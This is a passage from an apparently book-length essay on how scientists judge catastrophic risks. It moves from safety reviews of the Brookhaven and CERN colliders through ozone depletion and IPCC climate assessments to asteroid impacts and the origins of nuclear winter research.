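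Brookhaven's director asked Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself to write a report. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper. CERN also had an interest in the answer, because it was planning its own heavy-ion collisions.

Both groups gave theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets could exist, then turned to evidence from space. Cosmic rays are fast particles, some of them heavy nuclei, that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

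This assumes that natural collisions are similar enough to the collider's, but they can differ in how fast the debris moves. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies on at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave the debris almost motionless. The CERN theorists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, newly forming stars would sweep them up, and the strangelets would then destroy the stars in explosions that astronomers could see. From the number of stellar explosions observed, the theorists concluded that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below two in a hundred million.

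### Small bounds and large populations

Kent objected that nobody had asked whether a chance of two in a hundred million was small enough. He multiplied each group's limits by a world population of six billion.

| Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths if the chance were that high |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion (Brookhaven report, most favourable assumptions) | 0.12 |
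| 2 in 100 million (CERN paper, main result) | 120 |
| 2 in a million (Brookhaven report, intermediate assumptions) | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Brookhaven report, most cautious assumptions) | 60,000 |

Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad when the average number of deaths is the same. Alvaro de Rujula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But this is the normal way to compare risks, and a regulator would treat a radiation leak the same way.

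A better reply is that these figures are upper limits rather than estimates. Even if the risk is zero, the Moon's survival cannot show that, and Kent agrees that the risk is zero if current theory is right. But then the reassurance comes from the theory, whereas both groups had originally presented the evidence from space as sufficient by itself.

The physicists had also misread their own results. The CERN paper said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years, and if each carried a risk of one in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, its authors deleted the phrase and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. By then the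 government had authorised the collider, based partly on the original wording. Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the uncorrected version.

Even the corrected limits on the collider's risk are low by the usual 95 percent standard. Each one is the level of risk at which the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk that high. Meeting the standard would make the limits three times higher and raise the largest figure in the table to 180,000.

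For a stricter standard, Kent looked to British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the yearly chance of killing a handful of people at one in a million. If five people are at risk, that is an average of 0.000005 deaths a year. To keep to the same average, the yearly chance of killing all six billion people on Earth could be no more than about one in a million billion. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

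Some people at Brookhaven and CERN compared the risk from colliders with the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, which is roughly one in a billion per year. By that standard, a smaller artificial risk would be acceptable. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

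### When the safety argument is wrong

Any such limit also depends on the argument behind it being sound. Ord and colleagues applied their correction for hidden flaws to the CERN paper, whose argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent. The paper's limit is equivalent to a risk of two in a billion per year. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million per year, the possibility of a flaw adds three in a billion to the annual risk, which is more than the published limit. If that chance is one in a thousand, the added risk is three in a million, or 18,000 expected deaths a year in a population of six billion.

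In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival would therefore look the same to us even if planets were often destroyed, so it is not straightforward evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap by considering when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

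So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to mean that the experiment is dangerous, and here the repaired argument gave a lower figure than the original. This makes the correction hard to use, because the result depends almost entirely on how likely a disaster is if the argument fails, and nobody knows how to estimate that, as Ord and colleagues admit. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument for the safety of pencils is certain either. They answer that without any plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider differs because physicists have described how the disaster could happen, even if they don't believe it would.

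### Black holes at CERN

In 1999 the Brookhaven panel had also ruled out black holes, and said that a collider powerful enough to make dangerous ones would remain unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Two years later, Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and other theorists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole every second. The earlier calculation had assumed the familiar three dimensions of space, as almost anyone would have.

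CERN asked six scientists, one of them its own employee, to reassess the risk. In 2003 they reported that any such black hole would evaporate at once by emitting the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Most physicists accept the prediction, but nobody has observed the radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped persuade physicists, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". When critics of the collider cited this, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

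In 2007 CERN set up another group, whose five members all came from its own theory division. They relied on a long paper by Giddings and one of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, who disregarded Hawking radiation and considered what a stable black hole would do. It would start out far smaller than an atom and grow only when it ran into a particle. If the universe had seven or more dimensions, counting time, the Earth would last at least six billion years, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed it. If it had five, the Earth would last at least about 300,000 years.

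Giddings and Mangano did not think that 300,000 years was safe enough, so they went back to cosmic rays and found that the Earth's survival did not prove colliders safe. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. They needed a target dense enough to stop the fast ones. Neutron stars are easily dense enough, but their magnetic fields are so strong that cosmic rays might lose too much energy before striking the surface. White dwarfs, the compact remains of stars like the Sun, are less dense and often magnetic too, but the two physicists identified eight that were heavy enough, old enough and not too magnetic. If colliders could make black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays should have destroyed those eight stars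 long ago.

The safety case rests on several arguments, which is much better than a single long chain of reasoning, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and ordinary matter would have stopped charged ones inside the Earth long ago. If they are both stable and neutral, the survival of white dwarfs limits how fast they can grow. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the true figure would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below one in 10 to the power of 40 in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the figure is evidence of little more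 than Mangano's confidence.

CERN's group was less careful than the paper it relied on. Its report said that nature had already carried out the collider's experiments about a hundred thousand times on Earth, and that the planet still existed. Giddings and Mangano had explained in that paper why Earth's survival was not enough to rule out danger from black holes.

### Witnesses with something to lose

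Johnson traces some of this to the physicists' fear for their own field. In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a half-built machine in Texas that would have been larger than CERN's, and wrote off 2 billion dollars. Particle physicists lost their jobs, and universities hired fewer of them. Many physicists concluded that they had to stand together in future. Mangano told a conference in Oxford in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

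Career pressure is more likely to affect how hard physicists look for problems, and how they describe what they find, than to make them knowingly risk a disaster that would kill them too. Francesco Calogero, a theorist in Rome, discussed the Brookhaven debate privately with friends and colleagues, and wrote in 2000 that most of them seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. But he too thought that simple calculations ruled out black holes, and like everyone else he overlooked the possibility of extra dimensions.

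Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court but made little progress. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit, which Wagner had helped to bring, for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in France and Switzerland. A judge who did reach the substance of the case would have difficulty choosing witnesses, because almost everyone qualified to explain the physics has a career that depends on it, and the critics are mostly outsiders. One critic, the chaos theorist Otto Rössler, calculated that a black hole from the collider might consume the Earth in a little over five years. A specialist CERN had asked to comment found his argument invalid. The collider has run close to its full design energy since 2015, so Rössler's five years have passed, but this doesn't rule out a black hole that would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

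Judges usually decide whether to halt an activity by weighing the harm each side would suffer if it lost. Johnson argues that this method fails when one side alleges that the activity could end the world. He proposes that judges consider questions they are better able to answer: whether the underlying theory is likely to change, whether the scientific work contains mistakes, and whether the people who did it were careless, credulous or biased. Brookhaven would have done badly on the question of mistakes, and CERN's 2008 group would have had to explain why all its members worked at CERN. These would be good reasons to ask for another review, but a judge could not use them to determine whether strangelets exist.

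### Who should set the limit?

The insiders were good at the physics. Teller raised the danger himself, his colleagues checked it promptly, and LA-602 exaggerated the risk wherever the physics was uncertain. Giddings and Mangano found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument for black holes and spent months filling it, which few outsiders could have done.

The physicists were much worse at deciding how much risk to accept. Compton's reported limit was three in a million, the CERN theorists thought two in a hundred million was safe, and Kent wanted less than one in a quadrillion per year. Expertise in physics does not help anyone choose between these figures, because the choice depends on what the knowledge gained is worth and how bad extinction would be. The Brookhaven panel more or less conceded this when it withdrew its judgement about safety margins, but nobody else then decided how much risk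 was acceptable.

Kent's own limit may be impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. Applied strictly, the limit might stop any experiment that went beyond existing knowledge. Kent accepts that some experiments might have to wait, and suggests doing more theoretical work first and starting with cautious trials. He also grants that an experiment's benefits could justify some risk, but points out that nobody at Brookhaven had made that case. Price notes that decisions about risk often have to rely on experts' rough and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

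The best of these proposals divide the work of judging risk among different people. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and to involve experts who have no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that each then criticise the other. Disinterested experts would be hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Kent himself thanks the laboratory for financial support.

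It would help to begin earlier. The Brookhaven review started only months before the collider was due to run, and CERN's black-hole studies came long after it had decided to build its machine, which eventually cost about 10 billion dollars. By then, even a short delay is expensive, and a reviewer who finds a problem threatens thousands of careers. Discussing and fixing a limit before construction would have added almost no expense, and physicists could have designed the machine and its first experiments to meet it.

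## Ozone depletion and climate change: how scientific assessments handle alarming findings

Physicists can review a collider before they switch it on, but when chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, manufacturers had already been selling the chemicals responsible, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for decades. These compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine cooled refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. They seemed ideal for both uses because they were non-toxic and hardly reacted with anything.

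In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock used an instrument he had invented to test the air along a ship's route from England to Antarctica. Every sample contained traces of the chlorofluorocarbon CFC-11, and the atmosphere appeared to hold nearly all the CFC-11 ever made. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, Lovelock wrote in 1973 that chlorofluorocarbons posed "no conceivable hazard", and later found that he was completely wrong.

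### From spray cans to a treaty

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what would eventually happen to the CFCs. Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that neither he nor Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group, had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry.

They found that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. The molecules don't dissolve in rain, absorb visible light or react with the substances that break down most other gases, so they drift about for decades until they reach a height of 25 or 30 kilometres. Most of the ozone lies below that. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and it shields the ground from the Sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. Above the shield, ultraviolet light splits the CFCs and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

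Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with ozone again. One atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules in this way, and industry was releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Molina and Rowland published their warning in *Nature* in 1974 under the title *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*.

The following year, two research groups collected air with high-altitude balloons and found that CFC-11 thinned out with height as the pair had calculated. This confirmed that CFCs rose into the stratosphere and broke down there, but nobody had yet seen the ozone layer shrink. Waiting to see it shrink would increase the harm, because CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, has an average lifetime of 102 years. About 61 percent of the CFC-12 in the air today will still be there in fifty years.

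The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. DuPont helped pay for a research programme costing 3 to 5 million dollars, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

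Consumers and retailers moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The companies could switch because alternatives already existed. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) lists roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane. The US government banned most aerosol uses a few years later, but the governments of the main European producers did not.

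Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified a substitute called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but customers had no reason to pay more for it while CFCs were legal. The scientific case then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1983, the latest assessments would have supported the view that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated.

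In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third or more since the 1960s. Satellite measurements soon showed similar losses across the region. Models had predicted slow thinning over many decades, but they left out the role of clouds in the very cold polar air. Chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles, so much of the ozone disappears within weeks when sunlight returns in spring.

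Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the loss, but newspapers were now writing about a "hole", and US regulators and environmental groups demanded action. DuPont's scientists ran models in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would seriously deplete the ozone layer. That September the company publicly supported international limits, for which it also had commercial reasons. The aerosol ban had left US producers with too much capacity and flat prices, while CFC substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Only regulation could create a market for the substitutes, and a treaty would bind European competitors too.

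Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing as a compromise to halve CFC production by 2000. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had been saying that chlorine would keep accumulating unless the world immediately cut production by 85 percent.

Better evidence arrived within months, when research aircraft over the Antarctic detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still maintained in a letter to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*). Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out, which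 has put the ozone layer on the path to recovery (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*).

Pielke (2012), a political scientist, rejects the usual version of this history, in which science became certain, the public demanded action, governments negotiated a treaty and industry then invented substitutes. The dates support him, since governments signed the treaty before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole, and by then DuPont had known about one substitute, HFC-134a, for eleven years. But DuPont had shelved its research when estimates of the damage fell, and returned to it once the hole had made regulation likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that even in 1988 company officials thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least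 five years away. Governments acted when they knew that industry could make substitutes, but before it had done so.

### Erring on the side of least drama

In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists regularly assess climate research for governments, much as earlier panels had done for ozone. The economics of acting on climate change were far less favourable. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries had dominated CFC production. By contrast, every country burns fossil fuels, which supply about 87 percent of the world's energy, according to an essay in Asterisk. When a precaution is that expensive, the case for it depends heavily on how large a loss scientists say it would prevent.

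Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, although opponents of climate policy have often accused them of exaggerating. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In its authors' view, scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so tend to settle on the less alarming estimate.

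Sea level is their clearest example. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any of the models used in the 2007 assessment. None of the panel's projections up to then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although the frozen ground holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere.

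The West Antarctic ice sheet shows how such omissions come about. Its collapse would raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries or millennia. Before the 2007 assessment, new observations showed that parts of it were changing much faster than the models predicted. The scientists writing the assessment could have used the models anyway and explained their faults, or published the results of several rough methods side by side. They also considered presenting their total as a probable minimum. Instead, they assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly the same rate for the rest of the century, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, other scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres.

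Several of the assessment's authors told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. The researchers grant that it may have been, and the assessment did mention the omission. But a coastal planner who read only the range would have thought that scientists had ruled out a rise of one metre.

Their other main case is a warning that did not come true. In February 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than they expected, too few polar clouds formed, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused some people at the agency of wanting to create a panic. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Nearly twenty years later, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole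 did open over the Arctic, comparable to those in some Antarctic years.

NASA's warning was too alarming, so it is odd evidence for a habit of understatement. But it shows how a public mistake in one direction can make scientists more careful about erring in that direction only. Caviola and colleagues' experiments on the fear of blame suggest the same.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that several causes work together. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, so reporting a frightening result can make them look emotional. Large assessments need a consensus, and extreme possibilities are easily dropped while reaching one. Scientists also fear attacks from outside. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, told the team that climate scientists' best guesses had often been more alarming than the ones they put in recent IPCC reports. The team doubts that outside pressure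 fully explains the pattern, since many geologists also resisted the idea that an impact from space killed the dinosaurs, even though it threatened no industry.

### How well the projections held up

Climate scientists make a great many projections, and a few striking misses don't establish a bias. The record of the early assessments is mixed.

| IPCC projection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
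| 1990: about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked | About 0.19°C per decade over the 25 years to 2009 | Too high |
| 2001: warming since 1990 | In the upper part of the projected range by 2006 | About right |
| 2001: sea-level rise of under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| 2007: decline of Arctic summer sea ice | Faster than in any model | Too low |

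Temperature matters most because most of the other effects follow from it, and temperature projections show no consistent sign of understatement. In 2019 *The New York Times* ran an article called "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", which argued that they had long underestimated the danger. Climate scientists replied in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that the world had warmed about as much as researchers had projected since at least the 1980s. The 1990 temperature projection was too high, partly because people later emitted a little less greenhouse gas than it assumed, and partly because the models left out aerosols, airborne particles that cool the planet. Brysse and colleagues accept that it was too high, and cite a 2008 analysis by Pielke which found that the 1990 sea-level projection was too.

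The mistakes about ice may also have a simpler explanation than reticence. Alexis Berg, a Harvard climate researcher who took part in the review, attributes them to how little anyone knew about ice sheets at the time. Satellites did not observe the whole of Antarctica until the 1990s. Leading journals also published alarming papers, such as a 1978 *Nature* paper on the West Antarctic ice sheet with "a threat of disaster" in its title. The 1990 assessment discussed the same danger but described a major loss of ice as unlikely within the next century.

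The underestimates are also less independent than they seem. If scientists had no bias, five unrelated projections would all come out too low only one time in 32. But sea level rises because ice melts and water expands as it warms, so an error about ice or ocean heat also causes an error about sea level. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that two of the reviews they rely on use much of the same data.

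The essay in Asterisk accuses climate advocates, and some scientists, of exaggeration. One of its targets is RCP8.5, an emissions scenario in which coal use per person rises sixfold by 2100. Researchers often describe it as "business as usual" and use it in thousands of papers a year. The criticism of RCP8.5 is fair, but it doesn't refute Brysse and colleagues, because a scientist can be cautious about ice sheets and still put an extreme assumption about coal into the same model.

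The evidence fits a narrower claim better than a general bias. Assessment authors tend to leave out processes that they can't yet model. This can make a projection too alarming, as the missing aerosols did in 1990, but ice flow and thawing permafrost, the main omissions in later assessments, both add to the danger. Calling the 2007 sea-level figure a probable minimum would have dealt with much of the problem without requiring anybody to be more dramatic. The broader claim still has supporters, and Spratt (2025) took it up again in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

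### The "Climate Endgame" debate

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask in *Climate Endgame* whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide, or even lead to human extinction. They give the preference for least drama as one reason researchers have neglected the worst possible effects of climate change. Luke Kemp was then at the Cambridge centre for existential risk that Price co-founded.

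*Climate Endgame* defines extreme climate change as warming of at least 3°C by 2100, and sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. When the paper was published, the world was heading for between 2.1 and 3.9°C of warming. Even if we knew exactly how much carbon dioxide the air would contain, the warming would remain uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with an 18 percent chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. "We know least about the scenarios that matter most," lead author Luke Kemp said in a University of Cambridge press release. Researchers who searched the text of IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its likelihood would justify.

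The team worries more about what heat might set off than about heat alone. In one study they cite, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four main maize-growing regions rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. Countries might respond to bad harvests by banning food exports, which would spread the shortage and could help start wars. The team wants research on such chains of events and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change. They argue that knowing the worst case can prompt action, and say the idea of nuclear winter prompted action on disarmament.

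Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that worst cases deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor, which many researchers now consider implausible, accounted for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Kemp and colleagues had also used a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high-emissions scenario would lead to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming. Economists estimate that this much warming would do damage worth about 2 to 15 percent of world output in 2100, and most countries would still be much richer than they are now.

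They also warned that predictions of catastrophe can do harm. Inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues pointed out that a study can use a high-emissions scenario without examining famine, war or collapse. Lower emissions could also cause the same warming if the climate responds more strongly than expected. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. They calculated that even if each layer had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5 percent.

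The arithmetic is correct, but the 99 percent is an assumption, and changing it to 99.9 percent lowers the answer to 0.5 percent. The calculation also counts a bad result in any single layer as a catastrophe, although high emissions harm people only through their effects on later layers. It illustrates how risks can add up, but it can't be used to estimate the size of this one.

The two sides disagree less about temperature than they seem to. Burgess and colleagues consider warming of up to 3.5°C plausible, and 3.5°C counts as "extreme" under the definition in *Climate Endgame*. They disagree mainly about what that much warming would do. Estimates of economic damage can't settle this, because the models behind them mostly leave out the chains of failure that worry Kemp and colleagues. That omission is a good reason to study these failures, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

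In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that the proposed research would make climate change look unsolvable and so discourage people from acting. They preferred to put the effort into communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, small enough for residents to know and trust one another.

Kemp and colleagues answered in their *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that both could go ahead, and that there was no strong evidence that talking about extreme risks makes people fatalistic. Reviews comparing hopeful with frightening messages have found mixed results. One paper that Bhowmik and colleagues had cited even found that worry was the best single predictor of support for climate action. This finding is weaker than it looks, since people who already support climate action may worry more because they follow the subject. It also doesn't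 show how a frightening report would affect someone who isn't already worried. The effect may depend on whether they can do anything about the threat. People who heard about the ozone layer in 1975 could buy a different deodorant, and few responses to climate change are as easy.

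## Asteroid impacts and nuclear winter

Two other warnings of the 1980s were about cooling that would begin within days or weeks, unlike climate change, which builds up over decades. An asteroid impact could fill the upper atmosphere with dust, and a nuclear war could fill it with smoke. Either would block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries far from the explosions. Governments now pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids every clear night. Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the world.

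### The clay at Gubbio

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, laid down when the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. He wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father, the Nobel-winning physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, and cosmic dust delivers it at a roughly steady rate. The chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone on either side, far more than dust could explain.

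In June 1980 the four proposed in *Science* that an asteroid had struck the Earth, and they estimated its size from the iridium. If the whole planet had received as much as Gubbio, the total would be about 40,000 tonnes. Stony meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per tonne, so that much iridium would come from 80 billion tonnes of asteroid. The team assumed that only 22 percent of the asteroid had spread around the world, which implies a total mass of about 370 billion tonnes and a diameter of about 7 kilometres. Samples from Denmark held more iridium, and the team settled on a diameter of roughly 10 kilometres. They thought the dust would have kept the planet dark for several years, killing plants and then the animals that ate them.

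Geologists had spent a century and a half explaining the Earth's history by slow processes, and many disliked a physicist's theory of sudden catastrophe. Palaeontologists objected that dinosaurs seemed to have been dwindling already, and that in Montana nobody had found their bones in the last three metres of rock below the clay. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained that such gaps prove little, because fossils are so rare that the youngest one found is usually older than the last animal. If bones turn up at random, on average once every three metres, there is a 37 percent chance of finding none in the three metres of rock laid down just before a sudden extinction. Other critics blamed huge volcanic eruptions in India, and scientists still debate how much these contributed.

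The argument became personal. A *New York Times* editorial in 1985 advised astronomers to leave it to astrologers to look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. Three years later Luis Alvarez told the newspaper that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists. But even people who disliked him could check his hypothesis. Other laboratories found iridium in the same layer around the world, along with quartz grains deformed by a violent shock. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub, in Mexico. Geologists working for the Mexican oil company had described the structure at a conference ten years earlier, but hardly anyone in the extinction debate had noticed.

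### From the giggle factor to a routine search

Astronomers who asked when the next large asteroid would hit Earth found that officials had trouble taking the subject seriously, a problem they called the giggle factor. In 1990 Congress told NASA to study the threat. Two years later a team led by David Morrison proposed finding at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The search would cost about 50 million dollars, plus at least 10 million a year.

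The search was cheap for the risk. In 1994 Morrison and Clark Chapman estimated that an impact big enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. With the population of the time, that averages 2,800 deaths a year, or $28 billion, counting each death as a loss of $10 million. A search with a one in a hundred chance of preventing the disaster would still have been worth $280 million a year.

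In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that target by about 2011. In 2005 Congress set the harder target of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but in 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of them. Smaller objects can arrive without warning, like the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass.

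Astronomers also raised a false alarm. In March 1998 the international clearing house for asteroid observations announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might hit it, though this was unlikely. Within a day, astronomers used new calculations and old photographs to rule out a collision. They then agreed to check one another's results before announcing a threat. They also adopted the Torino scale, which rates each object from 0 to 10 according to its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy an impact would release.

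On 26 September 2022 NASA tested a way of deflecting an asteroid by flying its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success, but it changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. As a rule of thumb, a push along an asteroid's path around the Sun shifts its later position by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. After the same push, a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would take about 25 years to shift by the radius of the Earth, so deflection depends on finding the asteroid decades ahead.

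The warning system had its most public test in early 2025. In the last days of 2024, a telescope in Chile had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which was about 60 metres wide and capable of destroying a city. By late January the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 had passed 1 percent, the level at which an international network of astronomers notifies governments. The estimate reached 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell below 0.01 percent within a week.

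Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose that an asteroid's possible positions on the day of a possible impact form a strip 800,000 kilometres long. The Earth, 12,700 kilometres wide, takes up 1.6 percent of it. If better observations halve the strip and the Earth is still inside, the chance of impact doubles to 3.2 percent, and it keeps rising until an observation puts the Earth outside the strip. Astronomers explained at the time that the number would probably climb and then drop to zero. Caviola and colleagues' experiments suggest that explaining this in advance limits the blame for a false alarm.

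### How burning cities could cool the planet

Four of the five scientists who first calculated a nuclear winter had also modelled the dust cloud from the Alvarez team's proposed asteroid impact, and found that the darkness would have lasted for months rather than years. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the main history of nuclear winter, Lawrence Badash counts research on the dinosaurs' extinction among the theory's sources.

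Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, recounts that the environmental journal *Ambio* asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to describe what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. Crutzen and John Birks first modelled the ozone layer and found that a war would not deplete it much, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones. They then considered the fires, and showed in a 1982 paper that smoke could block much of the sunlight, but they did not calculate temperatures. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated them in a December 1983 *Science* paper, known as TTAPS after their initials.

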